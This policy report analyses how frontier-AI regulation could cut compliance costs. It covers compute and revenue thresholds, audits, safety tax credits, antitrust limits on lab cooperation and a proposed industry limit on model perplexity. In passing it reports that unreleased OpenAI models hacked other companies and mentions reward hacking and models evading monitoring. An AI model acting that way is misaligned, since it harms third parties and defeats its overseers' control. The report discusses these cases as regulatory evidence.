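Legislators can exempt small developers and let large ones reuse the same documents in several states without giving up much protection. Requiring labs only to publish their plans also costs little, but it protects the public only as well as the plans do. Other designs postpone a costly duty until models become dangerous or compliance becomes cheap. These could save the most, but they fail if nobody recognises in time that the duty should begin.

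### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold reduces costs by exempting the developers least able to pay them. Training computation was a sensible measure at first because only rich companies could afford much of it. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026).

Cheaper computing weakens that link. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in July 2026, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

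California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with this by covering a model only if it passed both a compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, instead recommend covering any model that passes either one. If a model must pass both, a developer can avoid coverage by staying below one, for example by paying people to write training data, which costs a lot of money but uses no computation. The drawback of covering models that pass either threshold is that more small developers are covered as prices fall, unless someone keeps raising the compute threshold. The paper suggests reviewing thresholds every three or six months.

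Compute thresholds can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of its reasoning model o1, was released in 2024 and beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover.

Reasoning models improve when they use more computation to answer a question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute thresholds takes this into account. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can usually make up for a hundredfold cut in training computation. Avoiding a threshold this way would be expensive for a lab with millions of customers. But a criminal may need only a few answers, so a model far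 below the threshold could still be dangerous.

### What counts towards the threshold

A developer can also stay below a threshold by choosing which training operations to count. Suppose it trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, keeps it private, and uses its answers to train a smaller model with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is above the American threshold of 10²⁶, but the developer is well below it if only the smaller model's own training counts. Casper and colleagues want both models' training to count. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of another DeepSeek model used in its training.

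Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Counting all fine-tuning prevents developers from disguising a second round of training as fine-tuning, but it could burden people who make small changes to existing models. At the end of 2024, one website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the computation in the original training. They wrote the proposal for an executive order by President Biden that is no longer in force, but the method could apply elsewhere. They based the threshold on the smallest improvement researchers could reliably distinguish from chance, a 2% fall in the model's prediction error. Under a standard formula, error is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.15, so a 2% fall takes about 14.4% more computation (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144).

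The weakness of this rule is that a model's average error reveals little about any one dangerous skill. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. The EU and California avoid this problem by including the computation used for fine-tuning in the total.

Legislators must also settle questions such as whether failed training runs count. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if states answer differently, one state's law might cover a model that another's does not.

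Developers have little reason to exploit these gaps while the duties are cheap. A lab would probably not redesign a model to avoid a $5 million bill, but it might do so to avoid a month's delay costing $0.7 billion. A threshold that works under today's laws could therefore fail under stricter laws.

### Leaving safety work out of the count

If safety work counts towards a computation threshold, a developer near the threshold has a reason to do less of it. Suppose a developer uses 98 units of computation to make a model capable and 4 to make it safe, and legal duties apply above 100 units. The developer could avoid those duties by halving its safety work.

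Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude from their compute count any work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national-security dangers or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify each exclusion in a report that an auditor could check. A recital to the EU's AI Act already points in this direction, since it describes the counted computation as work intended to enhance a model's capabilities.

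But much safety work also makes a model more useful, as InstructGPT's alignment training did, so a developer could label ordinary product improvements as safety work and exclude them too. Legislators could limit this by capping the exclusion at, say, 5% of the total.

An exclusion for safety work, if applied honestly, would seldom change which developers a law covers. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one sample week. For a developer with the same share, the exclusion matters only if its total computing is less than about 6.4% above the threshold. The exclusion would therefore give up little protection but help few developers.

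### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. A company could not avoid regulation by training smaller models and using more computation to answer questions, because spending on both would count. It might still try to stay under the threshold by labeling research spending as ordinary operations, but outside accountants already check large companies' books.

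California, New York and Illinois combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Illinois includes the revenue of affiliated companies, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so a lab can't avoid the threshold by splitting into two companies. A revenue threshold also gives labs no reason to cut safety spending, because that spending doesn't count toward the threshold.

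A revenue threshold misses companies that have money but no sales. A start-up that raised $3 billion and spent it on a frontier model before selling anything would escape most of the state laws' duties. A law that covered companies above either a revenue or a spending threshold would close this gap and still spare small firms.

### Publishing plans, meeting standards or following methods

A disclosure duty requires a lab to publish what it does about a risk. A performance standard requires the lab to achieve a certain result but lets it choose how. A prescriptive rule requires the lab to use a particular method.

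Disclosure costs the least and causes almost no delay, but a lab can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues in *the path for federal frontier ai governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its promise to pause.

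Current disclosure laws also leave out important events. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. Legislators could fix this by widening the definition of a reportable incident. This would add little work for labs, which have to investigate such events anyway.

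Performance standards let labs adopt cheaper methods as they discover them. If a 2025 law had required every lab to use filters like Anthropic's first version, Anthropic could not have switched to its newer filters, which cost about $2.8 billion a year less by the earlier estimate. A law that required only a certain success rate would have allowed the switch.

Prescriptive rules can raise costs, as the nuclear industry shows. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality-control requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel. These figures don't show whether the extra safety was worth the money.

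A performance standard works only if someone can measure the result. A regulator can test whether a filter blocks 95% of a secret list of dangerous requests, but it can't measure whether the yearly chance of losing control of a model is below one in a million. Where results are hard to measure, someone has to use judgement, and companies may object to that too. TechNet, an industry group, complained that Illinois's audit law would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

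The best choice therefore depends on the risk. Performance standards suit filters, and prescriptive rules suit basic security measures that are unlikely to become obsolete. For risks that nobody can yet measure, disclosure may be the only practical requirement, but outsiders need enough information to judge whether a lab's plan is adequate.

### Duties that begin when a danger appears

A conditional duty applies only after a model gains a dangerous ability or a risk reaches a set level. IFP proposes this approach for AI systems that automate AI research, which might improve faster than people can monitor them.

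Under IFP's proposal, the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If a lab passed that level, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into serving customers, building new applications or safety research. This should cost less than a complete pause, because the lab could still earn money from the computing power it moved.

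IFP does not think the evidence justifies such a shift now. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draft guidelines with the labs, and Congress to require labs to disclose incidents and how they manage risks. IFP says early measures should, among other things, cost little even if the danger never appears and avoid systematically disadvantaging more careful labs.

Setting the danger level in advance saves time in an emergency. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, if Congress started work only after a model passed that level and took 14 months to pass a law, models would by then be able to complete tasks four times as long.

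The main difficulty is knowing when a lab has passed the level. IFP reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's own tests showed its models improving faster than before, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. A lab that expects costly duties also has a reason not to look for such properties.

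Conditional duties therefore need a permanent duty to test models and report the results, which would be cheap by comparison. Even the highest cost estimate for the quarterly reports proposed under President Biden was less than $1 million a year per company. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research.

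### Rules that begin when compliance is cheap

In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger". Legislators would pass a safety rule now, but it would take effect only when AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. The two lawyers generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, and they present the idea as a compromise. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait, and opponents would commit now to a rule that takes effect later.

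Their example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover models that used more than $10 million of computation and could make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of engineering one. Today human experts have to do much of the testing for these abilities, which a small company may struggle to afford.

The rule would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met four conditions:

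- It can tell whether the law covers a model, with error rates of no more than 1% in each direction.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model.
- Every company subject to the law can buy it on fair terms.
- It produces a clear summary for people to review.

The following invented figures show how the trigger might work, assuming the test meets the last two conditions throughout:

| Year | Price per model | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Does the rule apply? |
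|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | 8% | 5% | No |
| 2 | $9,000 | 3% | 1% | No, because the test misses too many dangerous models |
| 3 | $6,000 | 1% | 1% | Yes, a month after the Secretary approves the test |

For a developer with a $10 million budget, the cost of the test falls from 1.5% of the budget in the first year to 0.06% in the third. But a 1% error rate can still produce many false alarms. If companies tested 1,000 models and 10 were dangerous, the test would correctly flag about 10 models and wrongly flag about 10 harmless ones. If experts then examined all 20 at $150,000 each, the average cost per model would rise from $6,000 to about $9,000. The rule would still be cheap, but about half of the flagged developers would face a delay even though their models were harmless.

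#### Who decides that the test is ready?

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that nothing in their example forces the Secretary to approve a test. An official who opposed the rule could delay it for years. Legislators could set a deadline, so that the rule takes effect by 2030 even without approval, but compliance might still be expensive then.

Even an official who supported the rule might struggle to show that a test works. For 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to try it on about 300 of them, assuming the test caught every one. Few such models may exist, and making more would be dangerous. O'Keefe and Frazier also note that a criminal could use the test to train a model that is better at making pathogens.

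#### What if the danger comes first?

The trigger could leave the public unprotected if models become dangerous before AI can automate compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this but argue that a model too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the risk depends on general ability.

Recent experience makes that argument less reassuring. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models could break into other companies' computers. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Causing harm may take only one success, while a reliable test has to work nearly every time. An automatability trigger is therefore better suited to duties such as routine reports than to the main protection against a catastrophe.

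#### Which costs would remain?

Automation reduces the cost of paperwork much more than the cost of delay. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will bring compliance costs close to zero, but the prediction covers only the cost of understanding a rule and showing that one has followed it, not the cost of changing a product. Ohm also expects some paperwork, such as a review by a company's board, to be hard to automate, and warns that cheap compliance could tempt governments to write rules too complex for people to understand.

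If a frontier lab automated 90% of a $5 million compliance bill, it would save $4.5 million. By the earlier estimate for a company of Anthropic's size, delaying a new model by five hours would cost more than that. If a rule required a six-month wait before release, AI could not shorten it, and the lab would also lose whatever its staff and computing power could have earned elsewhere.

Small developers would gain more from automation. If it cut a $1 million compliance bill to $100,000, a developer with a $10 million budget would spend 1% of that budget on compliance instead of 10%. Legislators could then lower their thresholds to cover more of the models they now exempt, so cheaper compliance might do more to extend protection than to help the largest labs.

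### One report for several governments

Labs can already reuse much of their California paperwork in New York, and Illinois's law is similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as largely harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, disagrees and describes Illinois as adding to a patchwork of state laws.

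OpenAI's behaviour supports the first view. Mondaq reports that the company published a single governance framework designed to fit all three laws. The main exception is Illinois's yearly audit, which labs must arrange from January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

If more states require audits, they could agree to accept each other's. At the earlier estimate of €4.3 million per full audit, three separate audits would cost €12.9 million. One audit, plus €0.3 million of extra work for each of the other two states, would cost €4.9 million. The €8 million saved matters little to a large lab, but qualified auditors are scarce, and they could use the time saved to audit other companies.

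A shared audit also removes the chance that a second auditor will catch what the first missed. If each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, two working independently would both miss it 4% of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both might rely on the same information from the lab. States could keep some of the benefit by sharing the audit but requiring a different auditor every few years.

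States should also accept only audits that meet their own standards. Illinois requires auditors to have proven expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, National Law Review reports. The White House Accord lets companies choose their auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises this approach as more flexible than government licensing. An audit that satisfied Illinois could probably also satisfy the Accord, but Illinois would give up protection if it accepted every audit done for the Accord.

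### Matching the depth of an audit to the risk

Governments can also save money by reserving the most thorough audits for the labs that pose the most risk. The four levels of assurance proposed by Brundage and colleagues differ in how long auditors spend and what they can see:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, with limited private information |
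| 2 | Several months or more | One or more systems, internal documents and staff from several departments |
| 3 | Several years | All models in full, with power to investigate any concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything needed to detect deliberate deception |

The earlier estimate of €4.3 million was for an audit of about level 2. If a level 1 audit took three specialists two months, it would cost about €0.4 million at the same rates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general.

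The cheaper audit can miss a lot. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might examine a company's safest product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so an audit of ChatGPT alone could easily have missed the danger. Audits at Levels 1 and 2 are also better at finding honest mistakes than fraud.

The level of audit should therefore depend on more than a company's size. Brundage and colleagues suggest deeper audits where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Based on the models of competition described earlier, a close race is probably one such case. Auditors could limit the cost by reviewing a company's management only occasionally, using software to monitor its products continuously, and returning in person after a major release or accident.

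Illinois sets one standard for all large developers but gives them time to prepare. Lawmakers passed the bill in May 2026, which left about a year and a half to train auditors before the audit requirement begins, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). The delay should make the first audits cheaper and better, but labs can operate without one until 2028.

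### The designs compared

The ratings below are judgements about how each design would affect developers. The last column gives the evidence behind them, which is often thin.

| Design | Paperwork cost | Delay cost | Evasion risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | None below it | None below it | High if duties are costly | o1-mini was small but capable |
| Revenue or spending threshold | Very low for small firms | None for small firms | Fairly low | None on evasion |
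| Safety work left out of the count | Slightly higher | No change | Moderate | None; only a proposal |
| Disclosure | Low | Almost none | High, because labs can promise less | Labs have weakened their own promises |
| Performance standard | Moderate | Depends on the standard | Moderate, because labs can train for the test | Anthropic found a much cheaper type of filter |
| Prescriptive rule | Moderate to high | Can be high | Low, but the method may become obsolete | Costs in the nuclear industry |
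| Conditional duty | Low at first | None at first, then possibly high | High without compulsory testing | Testers disagreed about the pace of progress |
| Automatability trigger | Low | No change | High, because an official can stall | None; only a proposal |
| Shared reports and audits | Lower | Slightly lower | Low if every state keeps its standards | OpenAI uses one framework for three states |
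| Tiered audits | Low at level 1 | Low if done alongside other testing | Moderate, because brief audits miss hidden models | Early trials of level 1 only |

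## Can governments share the cost or let labs coordinate?

Governments can pay for part of a lab's safety work, and they can reduce the legal risk for labs that cooperate. Subsidies may fund work that a lab would have done anyway. Agreements between labs could do more than subsidies to slow a race, but a joint promise to slow down may break antitrust law, and rivals would struggle to tell whether a lab had kept it.

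### Paying for safety through the tax code

According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, because they keep the rewards of powerful AI while the public bears the worst risks. The article proposes a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also let the government take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

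Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that rewards like these are more realistic than mandates while the US government is hostile to regulation. One model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, as frontier labs do, and the credit changed what they spent it on. But a drug regulator can tell whether a company's drug works. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that AI safety has no such clear end point, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of their article.

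Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for safety and security research. To claim it, a lab would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates the same group's proposal with a hypothetical lab that has $1 billion in profit and $40 million of qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of that $40 million, or $10 million, as income exempt from tax, which saves the lab only $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate rate. A true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

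### How much of the research is new?

Suppose a lab spent $100 million on safety research last year. This year it would spend $120 million without a credit and spends $130 million with one, so only $10 million of the research is new. The cost to taxpayers depends on which spending the credit covers:

| What the 25% credit covers | Credit | Public cost per new dollar | Public cost per new dollar if the lab also relabels $50 million |
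|---|---|---|---|
| All safety research, if the total exceeds last year's | $32.5 million | $3.25 | $4.50 |
| Only spending above last year's | $7.5 million | $0.75 | $2.00 |

Haykel's example matches the first row because Haykel applies the 25% rate to everything the lab spends. The cost to taxpayers also depends on how much research labs add in response to the credit. If this lab added $30 million instead of $10 million, each new dollar would cost taxpayers $1.25 in the first row and about $0.42 in the second, without relabelling.

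The second method is cheaper but gives a lab less reason to spend more. An extra dollar of spending this year earns a 25-cent credit but raises the baseline, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. The existing US research credit reduces this problem. Under its simplified method, according to Compute Law Blog, a company gets a credit worth 14% of its research spending above half of its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar therefore earns 14 cents now and reduces later credits by a total of 7 cents.

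OpenAI wants the Treasury to count more spending on rented computing power towards the existing R&D tax credit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*. This could make safety research cheaper, but capability research too, so it would not change a lab's choice between them.

In the last column of the table, the lab relabels $50 million of ordinary product work as "safety research", changes nothing else and collects another $12.5 million. The label would often be defensible, since much safety work also improves the product. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also let labs claim for research on privacy, fairness and how people work with AI, which many product teams do anyway.

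Arbel replies that labs already have every reason to fund capability research, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy to it. But a lab could relabel its existing work as safety research without diverting any money.

Narotzki warns that tax authorities may lack the technical expertise to judge whether research claimed as safety work is really meant to improve a product. The duty to publish would help, because outside researchers could spot mislabeled papers. Labs could still redact findings for security reasons, so the tax authority would need independent experts who could read the unredacted papers.

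A credit also can't make up for the time a lab loses to safety work. In the race models described earlier, paying for safety work did little to reduce risk when speed decided the winner, and cheaper computing power could increase it.

### Rewarding customers and giving prizes

Arbel would also give a tax credit, for example 10%, to customers who use AI services with a safety certificate. A certified lab could then charge about 11% more than an uncertified rival and still cost its customers the same after the credit. Foreign labs that wanted American customers would have a reason to seek certification too. But if all of Anthropic's customers qualified, a 10% credit on sales of $81 billion a year would cost the government $8.1 billion a year, nearly 70 times the rough cost of running Anthropic's newer filters.

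The government already encourages people to buy efficient appliances in this way, but a refrigerator's electricity use is easy to measure. Arbel's suggested criteria for AI include resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Nobody can yet certify that resistance reliably. A lab could also submit a carefully safeguarded version of its model for certification and sell a cheaper one. The certifier would catch this only by testing the live service without warning.

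Federal agencies could favour safer labs when they buy AI, and Arbel suggests also offering them faster security clearances and access to government data. However, a government can use its purchasing power against a cautious lab, as in Anthropic's dispute with the military.

Prizes cost much less. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for safety research, modelled on the Baldrige award for quality in business, which carries no cash. One estimate put the Baldrige award's benefits at about 820 times its costs, but the government institute that runs it commissioned the estimate. A medal for a published safety technique would be hard to win by cheating, because other researchers could try the technique themselves, but one for a lab's overall safety record might go to a lab that had hidden its accidents.

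### What antitrust law allows

Labs could share some costs by testing each other's models, and they could reduce competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, limits such agreements by banning those "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

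Felstead expects most safety cooperation to pass that test, including shared testing and the exchange of incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also guarantees the rule of reason for joint research contracts and for organisations that set technical standards. Labs still have to be careful, because sharing planned prices or release dates could help them collude.

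A joint pause is much riskier, because it restricts output and the 1993 law does not protect such restrictions. Felstead considers four ways to pause, taken from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, labs stop work on a type of model after tests reveal a dangerous ability. The last column below is a judgement about what outsiders could see.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk | Who might notice a lab that secretly continued |
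|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone | Low | Probably only its own staff |
| Labs sign an agreement to pause | High | An outside tester, if the contract gives it enough access |
| Labs make separate contracts with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause | Uncertain | The auditor |
| A law requires the pause | None | Government inspectors |

Anthropic's latest delay shows the weakness of the first approach. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement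 could bring legal penalties, so it probably did move the date. But outsiders still can't check when the delay ends.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. A legal requirement would avoid the antitrust problem, and Congress could give inspectors access to check that labs obeyed it.

### Why uncertainty is enough to stop cooperation

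Antitrust risk may keep a lab from cooperating even when the cooperation is probably legal. Suppose shared testing would save a lab $20 million, but its lawyers see a 2% chance of losing an antitrust case over $500 million in damages. Private plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses, or $1.5 billion here. The lab's expected loss is therefore $30 million, so it stays out. If the labs notified the government of a joint project under the 1993 law, they could limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. The lab's expected loss would then fall to $10 million, and cooperation would be worthwhile.

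In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the law less clear by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, so new guidelines may be possible. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan.

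Labs also have reason to fear private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On Felstead's analysis, Altman is probably right about shared testing, but a joint pause might well need a waiver.

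The subscribers' case looks weak if it rests only on public statements. They need to show an agreement, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to infer one just because competitors behave alike. US courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. But the companies must pay lawyers to make these arguments, and their executives may now say less to each other about safety.

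Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption could let labs hold back cheaper or better products and claim safety as the reason. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

Felstead suggests a narrow exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Congress could also amend the 1993 law to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Neither change would help labs catch a partner that cheated. A lab could join an incident-sharing scheme but keep its worst incident secret, and its partners might learn of it only through a leak.

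### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on limits to AI capabilities. In a November 2026 essay, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better, Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reported. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safeguards improved. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and the two men cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

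The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The better it predicts the actual text, the lower its perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that the company's models are now below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.8 is equivalent to a choice between 2.2.

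Small reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is the best argument for a limit based on loss, because labs could agree on one without first predicting which dangerous skill to test for.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal but objected that loss measures only pretraining. It doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

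| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed not to train models to a loss below 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the progress made in those years.

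Kaplan also warned that labs could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further concern from Anthropic that labs could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

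A limit might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of frontier labs, a year's progress would take about two years. The real effect would probably be smaller, because labs under a limit would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

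### Could a lab cheat on the limit?

Two labs with equally good models can report different losses because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose each model's total loss on a 100-word passage is 120. If one lab splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Only the second would have fallen below a limit of 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Labs could fix this by measuring loss per word or per character on the same text.

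Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. A lab near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction, so it might choose harder test passages. It could also stop pretraining just before the limit and continue much the same work under another name. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI calculates its published figures with its own code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

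An inspector could catch much of this by running a secret set of texts through each lab's models, including unreleased ones. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's leaders had been more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested an agreed yearly limit on capability growth and an international authority with the power to inspect AI systems.

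A limit on training computation might be easier to check, but a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, according to figures from Kaplan that IT之家 reports. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether the models can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the labs. This would leave fewer gaps, but labs would have more to argue about before agreeing on a limit.

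An agreement not to cross a limit might be an illegal restriction on output. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, which would reduce the legal risk. But a lab could then drop its limit, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Altman has linked the idea to the standards labs promised to develop under the White House Accord, which is also voluntary.

### Letting the industry police itself under supervision

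US law gives a private industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the power to write and enforce rules for stockbrokers. Most firms that sell investments to the public must join it and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of its rule changes and can overturn its penalties.

In a short EA Forum post, Mark proposes a similar body for AI labs. Each lab would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Researchers on loan from the labs would help write the rules for audits, and the body could require outside experts to test a model before its release. Because labs would fund it, it could pay its staff more than the government can. Mark leaves many details open, including how to set the fees.

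The fee structure would decide who bears the cost. Suppose the body costs $200 million a year and has eight members with combined revenue of $250 billion. An equal fee would be $25 million each, which is 5% of revenue for a lab that earns $500 million and 0.03% for one that earns $81 billion. If fees were proportional to revenue, the small lab would pay $0.4 million and the large one $65 million. That is fairer to the small lab, but the large one would provide almost a third of the budget, so the government would have to make payment compulsory to prevent it from threatening to withdraw its money.

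The board would be at clear risk of capture by the labs. If it had eight industry directors and eight independent ones, the labs would need to persuade only one independent director to win a vote. Mark answers that labs already influence policy through private lobbying, and a formal process would at least be public. This argument is stronger if independent directors hold a clear majority and the supervising agency can impose a rule the board has rejected.

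This arrangement would be the most likely, of those that labs might run themselves, to catch a cheating lab, provided its inspectors could examine unreleased models and internal records. The inspectors should not be on loan from rival labs, because those labs could learn commercial secrets from them. Rules approved by a government agency under a statute would also carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement.

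Punishing a lab that cheats would be harder than punishing a financial firm. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without disrupting the market. An AI body might have fewer than ten members, and suspending one of the largest would cut off millions of customers. Such a lab might doubt the threat, so the body would need penalties it could realistically use, such as large fines or a delay to the lab's next model.
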